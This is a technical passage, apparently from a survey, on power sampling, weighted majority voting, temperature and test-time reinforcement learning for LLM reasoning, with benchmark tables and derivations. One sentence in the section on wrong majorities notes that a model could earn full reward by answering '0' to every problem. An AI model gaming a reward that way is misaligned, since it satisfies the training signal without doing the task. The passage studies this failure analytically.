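Lowering the token temperature can give a different result from power sampling. Suppose the three A texts share a first token with probability 0.6 and differ only later. A temperature of 1/4 raises token probabilities to the fourth power at each step. The first token of the A texts then gets a weight of 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, compared with 0.0081 for B, so A wins about 94% of the time. Power sampling at power 4 still favours B, because it applies the power to the probability of each whole text, regardless of where the texts separate.

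Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) tested this kind of sharpening on three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters in the preprint *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. They drew eight ordinary samples per question at a temperature of 1 and weighted each vote by the cube of its text's probability, instead of drawing new samples from the powered distribution. The cube corresponds to power 4 because ordinary sampling already draws texts in proportion to their probability. The questions covered olympiad-level mathematics (LiveAoPSBench), university-level physics (PHYSICS) and programming (BigCodeBench). Exact matching would split the votes on the programming tasks, so the researchers chose the program most similar to the others.

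| Benchmark and model | One sample | Plain vote of eight | Vote weighted for power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveAoPSBench, Nemotron-4B | 21.5% | 34.1% | 15.7% |
| LiveAoPSBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2% | 64.7% | 62.9% |
| LiveAoPSBench, Ministral-8B | 44.2% | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| PHYSICS, Nemotron-4B | 18.9% | 23.9% | 16.9% |
| PHYSICS, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 72.9% | 71.0% |
| PHYSICS, Ministral-8B | 36.0% | 43.2% | 39.3% |
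| BigCodeBench, Nemotron-4B | 17.5% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4% | 36.6% | 38.3% |
| BigCodeBench, Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 33.4% | 34.8% |

Sharpening lowered accuracy in seven of the nine settings, by up to 18.5 points, even though it could make correct texts more probable. In one setting that Yang and colleagues use as an illustration, the typical probability of the correct answer rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but its lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

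If these figures are averages over questions, a simple explanation is that nearly all the weight on each question went to just one of the eight texts. A correct answer at 0.464 with a lead of −0.072 puts the strongest wrong answer at 0.536, and the two add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a third answer. The weighted vote would then return the likeliest text's answer, and its accuracy would equal the average probability of the correct answer. Ministral's weighted score on LiveAoPSBench was 46.4%, which matches. On this reading, the likeliest text was right slightly more often than a random sample but less often than a vote of all eight.

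Long texts easily produce such extreme weights. If two solutions of 2,000 tokens have average log-probabilities per token of −0.30 and −0.31, their total log-probabilities differ by 20, so cubing the probabilities makes one solution's weight e⁶⁰ times the other's. When a question's samples have nearly equal probabilities, the same power changes little. Yang and colleagues identify this unevenness across questions as one of two reasons for the losses. The other is the problem in the A/B example, where sharpening reduces the combined support of several moderately likely texts.

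The experiment is a better test of weighting eight ordinary samples than of voting on many true power samples. The powered distribution may give high probability to texts that rarely appear among eight ordinary samples, and weighting can't recover a text that wasn't sampled. Yang and colleagues compared repeated power sampling with a weighted shortcut on 1,118 other questions, and the two methods chose the same answer 99.55% of the time. But that shortcut weighted the outputs of a power-sampling run, whereas the main experiments weighted ordinary samples. Accuracy in that check was also about 91%, so probably few of the votes were close.

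Yang and colleagues' proposed fix ranks the eight texts by probability and gives higher-ranked ones modestly larger weights. It improved on plain voting in five settings, tied in one and did worse in three, with changes between −1.0 and +1.5 points. With the published settings, the likeliest text counts only about one and a half times as much as the least likely. So when the votes are for exact answers, the method mainly breaks ties and can almost never overturn even a one-vote lead. It avoids the large losses because it stays close to plain voting.

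### Marginal sharpening on mathematics and code

Arzhantsev and colleagues tested marginal sharpening, which applies the power to answers instead of whole texts, on three Qwen3 models with a limit of 8,192 tokens per output. Marginal sharpening and voting each used 32 reasoning texts per problem, while power sampling returned one text at power 4. The table gives marginal sharpening's results at power 4. HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench are programming benchmarks that check solutions by running them.

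| Benchmark and model | One sample | Power sampling | Vote of 32 | Marginal sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 1.7B | 80.6% | 76.2% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| MATH-500, 4B | 70.9% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500, 8B | 84.5% | – | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| HumanEval+, 1.7B | 72.2% | 71.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| HumanEval+, 4B | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| HumanEval+, 8B | 84.0% | – | 85.4% | 86.0% |
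| LiveCodeBench, 1.7B | 22.7% | 23.4% | 22.9% | 26.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, 4B | 26.6% | 30.3% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, 8B | 29.6% | – | 30.9% | 34.9% |

On MATH-500, voting beat marginal sharpening by 0.4 to 1.6 points. That is about what one would expect from a method that approximates the same goal, on a benchmark where a program can easily tell when two answers match. On code, where voting on exact text gains little, marginal sharpening did better in all six comparisons. The LiveCodeBench scores for both methods are all multiples of 1/175, which suggests that the benchmark had 175 problems and that marginal sharpening led by six or seven of them for each model. On HumanEval+, its leads for the smallest and largest models were too small to mean much.

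The token limit may explain part of the gain over a single sample. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Althoubi measured about 95% for single samples from Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, about ten points higher than here. Some outputs here probably ran out of tokens before giving an answer, and a method that draws 32 texts can use the ones that finished. Tightening the limit to 2,048 tokens also widened the gap between the two methods, with the 8B model scoring 60.2% by voting and 52.8% by marginal sharpening.

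Marginal sharpening was much faster than power sampling, which repeatedly rewrites parts of a text. On HumanEval+ with the 4B model, marginal sharpening took about 3 minutes per problem and power sampling took 115. The 8B model has no power-sampling results because a single prompt took more than four hours. On mathematics, power sampling scored below one ordinary sample in both models tested. The paper gives the 4B model's MATH-500 score with power sampling as 69.4% in one table and 64.8% in another, but both are below the 70.9% for a single sample.

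Raising the power from 4 to 32, with the same number of reasoning texts, changed accuracy by less than two points in every comparison. With 32 texts, a higher power leaves fewer separate groups to average over, so a rougher approximation may have offset any benefit from stronger sharpening.

### Temperature and the number of votes

Temperature can change both the most common answer and the number of votes needed to find it. To see both effects in the A/B example, suppose A is correct, the four main texts diverge at the first token, and the remaining 0.1 of probability is spread evenly over 100 texts that each give a different wrong answer.

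| Temperature | A (correct) | B | All other answers | Result of a very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 47% | 53% | almost 0% | B |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | A |
| 2 | 27% | 11% | 63% | A |

Raising the temperature from its lowest value to 2 reduces single-sample accuracy from 47% to 27%, but a large vote goes from almost always wrong to almost always right because the other errors scatter. The tighter convergence bound from earlier implies that reaching this reliability takes about one and a half times as many votes as at a temperature of 1.

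*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* reports the same trade-off on GSM8K and MATH. Li and colleagues varied the temperature in steps of 0.1. As the temperature rose, single-sample accuracy tended to fall, while the accuracy of very large votes tended to rise, often peaking at a temperature near 1.0. The best temperature was lower with fewer samples, so a small vote may work better when the samples are less varied.

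One adaptive method changes the temperature for each question as votes arrive. It draws five samples and measures the gap between the vote shares of the two leading answers. If the gap is well below a threshold, the method lowers the temperature by 0.1 to make the samples agree more. If the gap is well above the threshold, it raises the temperature by 0.1 to add variety. It samples until half the budget is gone, adjusts the temperature once more, uses the rest of the budget and counts all the votes together.

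The threshold is 1.16/√*N* for *N* samples, or about 0.26 for 20. Li and colleagues derive it from a test meant to have a 5% error rate, but they treat the two vote shares as independent. When only two answers compete, every vote for one is a vote lost to the other, so the difference between their shares is noisier than they assume, and the error rate at the threshold is about 12%. A large early lead is therefore weaker evidence than the derivation suggests, though this matters less for adjusting a temperature than it would for certifying a winner.

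Li and colleagues compared the adaptive method with fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 on 15 models, none newer than 2024. For votes of 40 samples on MATH, the adaptive method raised accuracy by an average of about 0.9 points across all starting temperatures and models. With the best starting temperature for each method, the gain was only about 0.2 points, so the adaptive method mostly makes up for a poor starting temperature. In the model they analysed, it raised a low starting temperature on at least 80% of questions, so a simple rule that always raised a low temperature might achieve much of the gain.

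### Giving some votes more weight

A weighted vote leaves the samples as they are but changes how much each one counts. In Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, the weight comes from the model's confidence in its own solution. After each solution, the program adds a sentence in which the model rates its answer as 0 or 1, and it reads off the probability of a 1. This costs about 20 extra input tokens and one output token per sample. If *c_i* is the confidence in sample *i*, the method chooses

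$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_i \mathbf{1}(a_i=a)\,e^{c_i/s}.$$

The constant *s* controls how much confidence affects the vote. A very large *s* gives a plain vote, while a very small one returns the answer of the most confident sample. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned *s* for each model on a tenth of the questions from the same four benchmarks they used for testing.

Across nine open models from 2024, the method improved accuracy by an average of 1.6% with five samples and 1.1% with ten, relative to plain voting. On average, a weighted vote of ten samples matched a plain vote of 18.6. The reduction in samples looks much larger than the gain in accuracy because extra samples barely improve plain voting by that point, so it needs many more of them to match even a small gain.

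The published 95% interval for the gain from ten samples is narrow, from 0.96 to 1.10. The calculation assumes that about 150,000 pairs of model and question are independent, although all nine models answered the same questions. Even if the nine results for each question were perfectly correlated, the interval would be only three times as wide and still well above zero.

Much of the gain came from breaking ties. Using confidence only when a plain vote was tied improved on plain voting by 1.3% with five samples and 0.7% with ten. Always returning the most confident sample did worse than plain voting, by 1.9% and 4.5% respectively. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a 2026 paper on training models to report their confidence, reports a similar pattern on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. With 16 samples, plain voting scored 78.59%, weighted voting 79.05% and the most confident sample 77.75%.

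Althoubi reached a more negative conclusion about weighting after testing seven weighted votes on eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 combinations. Six votes each used one signal, such as answer probability or output length, and the seventh used a fitted mixture of all six. After a correction for the number of tests, no combination was significantly better than plain voting. Before the correction, five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

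But these tests had little chance of finding a gain. The weighted and plain votes differed in only 1,010 of 65,576 cases, fewer than four per combination on average. With 280 tests, the correction requires a p-value below about 0.0002 for the best result. In a simple test of wins against losses, that takes at least 13 changed results, all in favour of the weighted vote, so most combinations could not have passed even if every change had been an improvement. One of the six signals was agreement, and weighting votes by agreement doesn't change which answer leads, so 40 of the 280 tests could not have shown a gain.

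When the weighted and plain votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the remaining cases, weighting added about 0.2 points overall. This would be strong evidence of a real gain if the 1,010 cases were independent, but it is much weaker because the seven methods reweighted the same samples. Althoubi's results are compatible with a small benefit from weighting, though probably a smaller one than Taubenfeld and colleagues found.

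Several differences in design could explain a smaller benefit:

- **Accuracy.** Half of Althoubi's models reason at length, and these were right about 96% of the time on MATH-500, which leaves few close votes for a weight to decide.
- **Choice of signal.** Taubenfeld and colleagues' best signal was the model's check of its own solution. At most one of Althoubi's six signals was of this kind.
- **Tuning.** Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned *s* on questions from the test benchmarks. With ten samples, the gain fell from 1.1% to 0.8% when they used the raw confidence as the weight. Althoubi fitted the mixture on MATH-500 alone and applied it to the other benchmarks as well.

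The number of samples probably isn't the reason, since Althoubi used eight and Taubenfeld and colleagues tested both five and ten. Reasoning may also change what a signal indicates. In Althoubi's fitted mixture for Qwen3-8B, a high answer probability counted for an answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. This reversal did not occur in the 32B model, and Althoubi published no uncertainty intervals for the fitted weights.

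Taubenfeld and colleagues measured how well each signal separated samples of the same question by pairing right and wrong samples and counting how often the right one had the higher confidence. With the best signal, the right sample had the higher confidence in 62.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With the signal whose stated confidence best matched its average accuracy, the figure was only 52.2%, and weighting by that signal produced the smallest gain.

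*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses the regeneration test mentioned earlier to weight votes, giving more weight to answers that come back when the model finishes a cut-off reasoning text again. The paper proves that, with two possible answers, this weighting beats plain voting if correct answers come back more often than wrong ones in this test. It presents the weighting as a way to recover a correct answer that is less common than a wrong one.

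With only two possible answers, however, it is hard for a less common correct answer to come back more often than the wrong one. If the program cuts every text after the same number of tokens and keeps the sampling settings the same, regenerated answers have the same overall distribution as the originals. Changes from right to wrong must then be as common as changes from wrong to right, so the less common answer loses a larger share of its samples. Suppose 40% of samples are right and 10% of all samples change in each direction. The correct answer comes back in 30 of 40 cases (75%) and the wrong one in 50 of 60 (83%). Cutting at a fraction of each text's length can upset this balance, and with three or more answers, a less common correct answer can come back more often than the leading wrong one. The method is therefore more promising for open-ended questions than for yes-or-no ones.

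## Training a model on its own majority answers

*Test-time reinforcement learning*, or TTRL, uses the vote to change the model's weights, whereas reweighting votes or changing the temperature affects only the current question. The model answers questions that have no answer key, and training makes its most common answer to each one more likely. After enough training, a single sample should usually give the answer that previously required a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *TTRL*.

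### One update

For each question, an update has four steps:

1. Draw 64 samples from the current model.
2. Take the most common answer as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the samples for training. Give a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the weights so that rewarded texts become more likely and the others less likely.

The updated model draws new samples the next time the question comes up, so the label can change during training.

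In step 4, Zuo and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if 20 of the 32 samples match the label, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each matching sample then gets a weight of +0.77 in the update, and each of the others gets −1.29. If all 32 match, every weight is zero and the question has no effect on the update.

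### The original experiments

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the questions from one benchmark at a time, without the correct answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The table shows single-sample accuracy before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8% | 28.6 → 48.9% | 32.7 → 73.0% | 24.9 → 26.1% |
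| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3% | 34.8 → 56.6% | 60.5 → 80.5% | 31.8 → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0% | 32.6 → 59.3% | 55.8 → 83.2% | 33.2 → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7% | 57.8 → 69.1% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |

The gains were large in mathematics and small on GPQA-Diamond, where voting itself had added only 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B in Bahuguna's test.

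Some of the improvement in mathematics probably came from learning to finish within the token limit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels but 36.3% on the middle one. It used about 2,300 tokens per easy problem, with a limit of 3,072. After training on the easy problems alone, it scored 71.2% on them and used about 620 tokens per problem. A response that runs out of tokens has no answer to match the label, so training rewards responses that finish. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer case, in which TTRL raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 from 0% to 36.4% with a limit of 2,560 tokens.

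Token limits are less likely to explain the gain in DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a reasoning model that Zuo and colleagues trained with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 51.7% to 69.2%, a difference of about five problems out of 30.

### Why the reward sharpens the answer distribution

A simplified model of training on one question shows where the reward leads. Give each answer its own adjustable score, and let its probability be proportional to the exponential of that score. Reward each sample by the chance that another sample agrees with it, which for answer *i* is just its probability *p_i*. Finally, assume that training follows the average update exactly, with no sampling noise. Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyse this model in the preprint *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. In its simplest version, the score of answer *i* changes at a rate of *p_i* minus the average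 reward. The average is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i - p_j.$$

The log-odds of the mode against any other answer therefore grow at a rate equal to the difference between the two answers' probabilities. This difference starts at *D* or more and only increases, so the odds of each other answer against the mode shrink at least as fast as *e*^(−*Dt*), and the probability of the mode approaches 1.

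For the 40/30/30 split, updates of size 1 raise the leading answer from 40% to 42% after one step, 65% after five and 99% after ten. The increase is slow at first because the lead is small, then speeds up as the lead grows.

Hwang and Hwang prove that the standard form of the update also leads almost every starting distribution to its initial mode, even when it includes a weak pull toward a uniform distribution. TTRL's own reward depends on a vote among a limited number of samples, so chance can sometimes change the winner. More broadly, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) finds that rewards based only on the model's own outputs, including its confidence, all sharpen the model's initial distribution.

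### Self-improvement as sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that a model can improve without any outside information because training makes knowledge it already has easier to reach. For instance, it is easy to calculate the probability of a given text, but finding the most probable text can be extremely hard. Training can do that search in advance, so that one ordinary sample is enough later.

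Their framework gives each text *y* a score *r*(*y*), calculated from the model itself. They call a model *sharpened* if, on nearly all prompts, it puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring texts. One way to get there is to maximize the average score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model π. The ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

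If the score is the log-probability of the text, this equals π raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which is the target of power sampling. Huang and colleagues also describe majority voting as a score equal to the total probability of all texts that share *y*'s answer. With that score, the probabilities of all texts ending in the same answer are multiplied by the same factor.

The two scores can favour different answers. With β = 1/3, the log-probability score is equivalent to raising each text's probability to the power 4 and renormalising. In the earlier example with three texts for A and one for B, this makes B the more likely answer, while the voting score gives A about 81%.

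TTRL also penalizes moving away from the original model, but with a coefficient of only 0.001, according to Hwang and Hwang. Under the formula, a reward of 1 would multiply the odds of the majority answer by *e*^1000 if the label stayed fixed. The formula leaves out details of GRPO, but a penalty this weak would hardly limit sharpening.

The theory assumes that the original model produces high-scoring outputs often enough for training to find them. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the most probable of 50 outputs per prompt. Compared with the original model's greedy answers, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH and 1.8% on GSM8K. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, which makes the gains look somewhat larger. They did not train on majority answers. Without training, however, majority voting generally improved accuracy more than choosing the most probable output.

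### How accuracy can rise above the first vote

If training moved the model toward its initial most common answer on every question, single-sample accuracy would approach the share of questions on which that answer was correct. This alone can raise average accuracy, as voting does. It could explain most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on AIME 2024, where 37% of the initial majority labels were correct and single-sample accuracy ended at 40.2%.

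Other results were well above that limit. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single-sample accuracy on AMC was more than 20 points higher than the original model's accuracy with 16-sample voting. The simplified model can't produce such a gain because it treats each question separately. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so learning from correct majorities on some questions can change its most common answer to others. Zuo and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its accuracy on the others. The model could have learned to reason better, to finish and format its answers more reliably, or both.

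They also suggest that training works because most rewards are correct even when the label is wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answer would have given. A wrong sample still gets the correct reward of 0 if it differs from the wrong label, which is common when the model's wrong answers vary.

This figure is weak evidence that training moves a model toward correct answers. If a model is right 12.9% of the time, giving every sample a reward of 0 would be correct 87% of the time and teach it nothing. Suppose instead that, of 64 samples, 10 share a wrong answer, 4 are correct and 50 give other wrong answers. Using the most common answer as the label gives 78% of the samples the right reward, but it rewards only wrong answers, and the update makes the four correct samples less likely.

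### Wrong majorities that reinforce themselves

The derivation never uses the correct answer, so it also applies when the most common answer is wrong. If B were correct in the 40/30/30 example, its probability would still fall from 30% to under 1% in ten steps. Liao and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a wrong majority answer is rewarded, becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin.

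Liao and colleagues found that the majority was wrong much more often on harder problems in tests on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. The earlier figures suggest that the difference can be large. The most common answer was wrong on 27% of MATH-500 problems in Li and Long's test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while 63% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial labels on AIME 2024 were wrong. Training therefore helps less on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level of MATH-500 separately, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

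Shared weights also make it possible for a model to earn the full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem, as Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. They instead reward solutions whose intermediate steps point consistently to their own final answer. When He and colleagues tested several self-generated rewards, accuracy rose and then fell with every one. Small training sets avoided the collapse, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong, so the researchers consider the method better suited to adapting a model to a few questions than to large-scale training.

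### Checking the votes with a program

Liao and colleagues tried to correct wrong labels with evidence from outside the vote. A second model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's final answer, the solution gets several votes instead of one. The rest of TTRL stays the same.

Suppose 30 of 64 samples give the same wrong answer and 20 give the correct one. If the check confirms 15 of the correct solutions and 3 of the wrong ones, and each confirmed solution counts as five votes instead of one, the correct answer wins by 80 votes to 42.

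In tests of five models on three benchmarks, the method improved on TTRL in all 15 comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. The average gain was 2.8 points on AIME 2024, 2.5 on AMC and 1.7 on MATH-500. The largest gain was on AIME, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Many of the gains are within the reported variation between runs, so the evidence is mainly their consistency across comparisons.

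Running a program catches arithmetic slips more reliably than misunderstandings. If the solution and the program are based on the same misreading of the problem, the check will confirm the wrong answer.

When a question has several valid answers, rewarding only the most common one makes the model stop giving the others. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses this case and notes that most proposed improvements to TTRL still depend on how often an answer appears.

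### Predicting which answer wins

When two answers are nearly tied, chance in the early votes can decide which one training reinforces. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) study this in another preprint, *The Race Is Decided Early!*. Let *g* be the initial log-odds of the leading answer against the runner-up, and η the size of each update. If each answer has its own score and the updates are small,

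$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where σ measures the noise in the votes. Smaller updates favour the leader because more votes take place before either answer gets far ahead. In one of their simulated examples, with eight samples per vote, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the formula, updates a quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%.

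In a real network, all the answers depend on the same weights, so making a third answer less likely can also lower the probability of one of the two leading answers. Hwang and colleagues tested whether they could predict which answer would win by measuring these side effects before training. They used 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, and the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Each run trained a model on one question until one letter reached 95% probability.

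The next table gives the *Brier score* for runs that had an uncertain outcome and in which the calculation predicted that the two leading letters would stay ahead of the rest. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

| Model | Simulation of training | Formula with side effects | Formula without them |
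|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |

For the two smaller models, the formula without side effects did little or no better than a coin toss, so the initial lead alone predicts close contests poorly. The predicted probabilities were sometimes too extreme or too cautious, and Hwang and colleagues don't claim that they are well calibrated.

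A change of winner isn't always harmful. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions.

### When a bonus for rare answers prevents collapse

Training can also include an incentive to spread probability over several answers, known as *exploration*. For an incentive that pulls ten answers toward equal probability, Hwang and Hwang calculated that one answer comes to dominate if the incentive's coefficient is below 0.1 and that none does if it is above 0.28. Between those values, the result depends on the starting distribution.

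A bonus for rare answers has a threshold that is easy to derive. Suppose *G* − 1 of *G* samples agree and one differs. The bonus is *c* times the logarithm of *G* divided by the number of samples that share the answer. Each majority sample gets 1 + *c* log(*G*/(*G* − 1)), and the lone sample gets *c* log *G*. The lone sample scores higher when

$$c > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)},$$

which is 0.514 for groups of eight. If the program adds the bonus after GRPO has divided the rewards by their standard deviation, the threshold is two to three times as high, because the division has already enlarged the reward for agreeing.

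Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which wrote full solutions to 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that half of the initial majority answers were wrong. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of the usable samples gave the same answer.

| Training for 200 steps | Problems collapsed |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 66% to 79% |
| Bonus of 0.6 before the division | 0% to 2% |
| Bonus of 0.6 after the division | 62% to 77% |

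Training without a bonus raised single-sample accuracy from 35.4% to 48.1%, close to the 50% that would result if the model always gave the answer that was most common before training. Training with the bonus that prevented collapse raised accuracy only to 36.5%.

In the simplified model, this kind of exploration can't correct a wrong majority because it treats all answers alike and so never changes their ranking. Correcting the majority requires information that distinguishes the answers, such as the result of a program that checks them, and the correct answer must still appear in some samples.

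### Training compared with voting at the time of use

When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more votes makes that answer more likely to win but leaves the model unchanged for the next question. TTRL updates the model's weights, which changes its later samples. This can save computation later, since one sample may replace many, but the training takes a lot of computation. Zuo and colleagues trained for 80 episodes on AIME. If an episode is one pass through the problems, that is 5,120 samples per problem, compared with 64 for a single large vote. *SelectTTRL* (2026) points out that much of this computation may go to problems the model already solves reliably. Zuo and colleagues compared single samples from the trained model with the original model's 64-sample vote, but not for equal amounts of computation.

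Hwang and Hwang measured this loss of variety. With 32 samples, coverage was 71.0% after training with the bonus and 56.1% after training without it. When a separate scoring model chose the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 60.3% with samples from the untrained model, 56.9% after training with the bonus and 52.6% after training without it. TTRL thus made a single sample more accurate but gave a verifier a worse set of candidates. Voting without training avoids this tradeoff, because the same stored samples remain available for other selection methods.

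Training on one question can also change the answer to another. In Hwang and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, the initially leading answer won 83% of the time when each question had its own copy of the model, but only 68% of the time when 64 questions shared one copy. Zuo and colleagues' benchmark improvements show that such effects can help, but their tests covered only reasoning tasks. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the concern that a system that kept learning in use would also depend on which questions people happened to ask.

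Further training may not undo a wrong choice, though an operator who has saved the original weights can restore them. Hwang and colleagues continued training on 1,792 questions after one answer had reached 95%, and no other answer overtook it. In Hwang and Hwang's multiple-choice tests, strong enough exploration made a collapsed model spread its answers again but did not favor the correct one.
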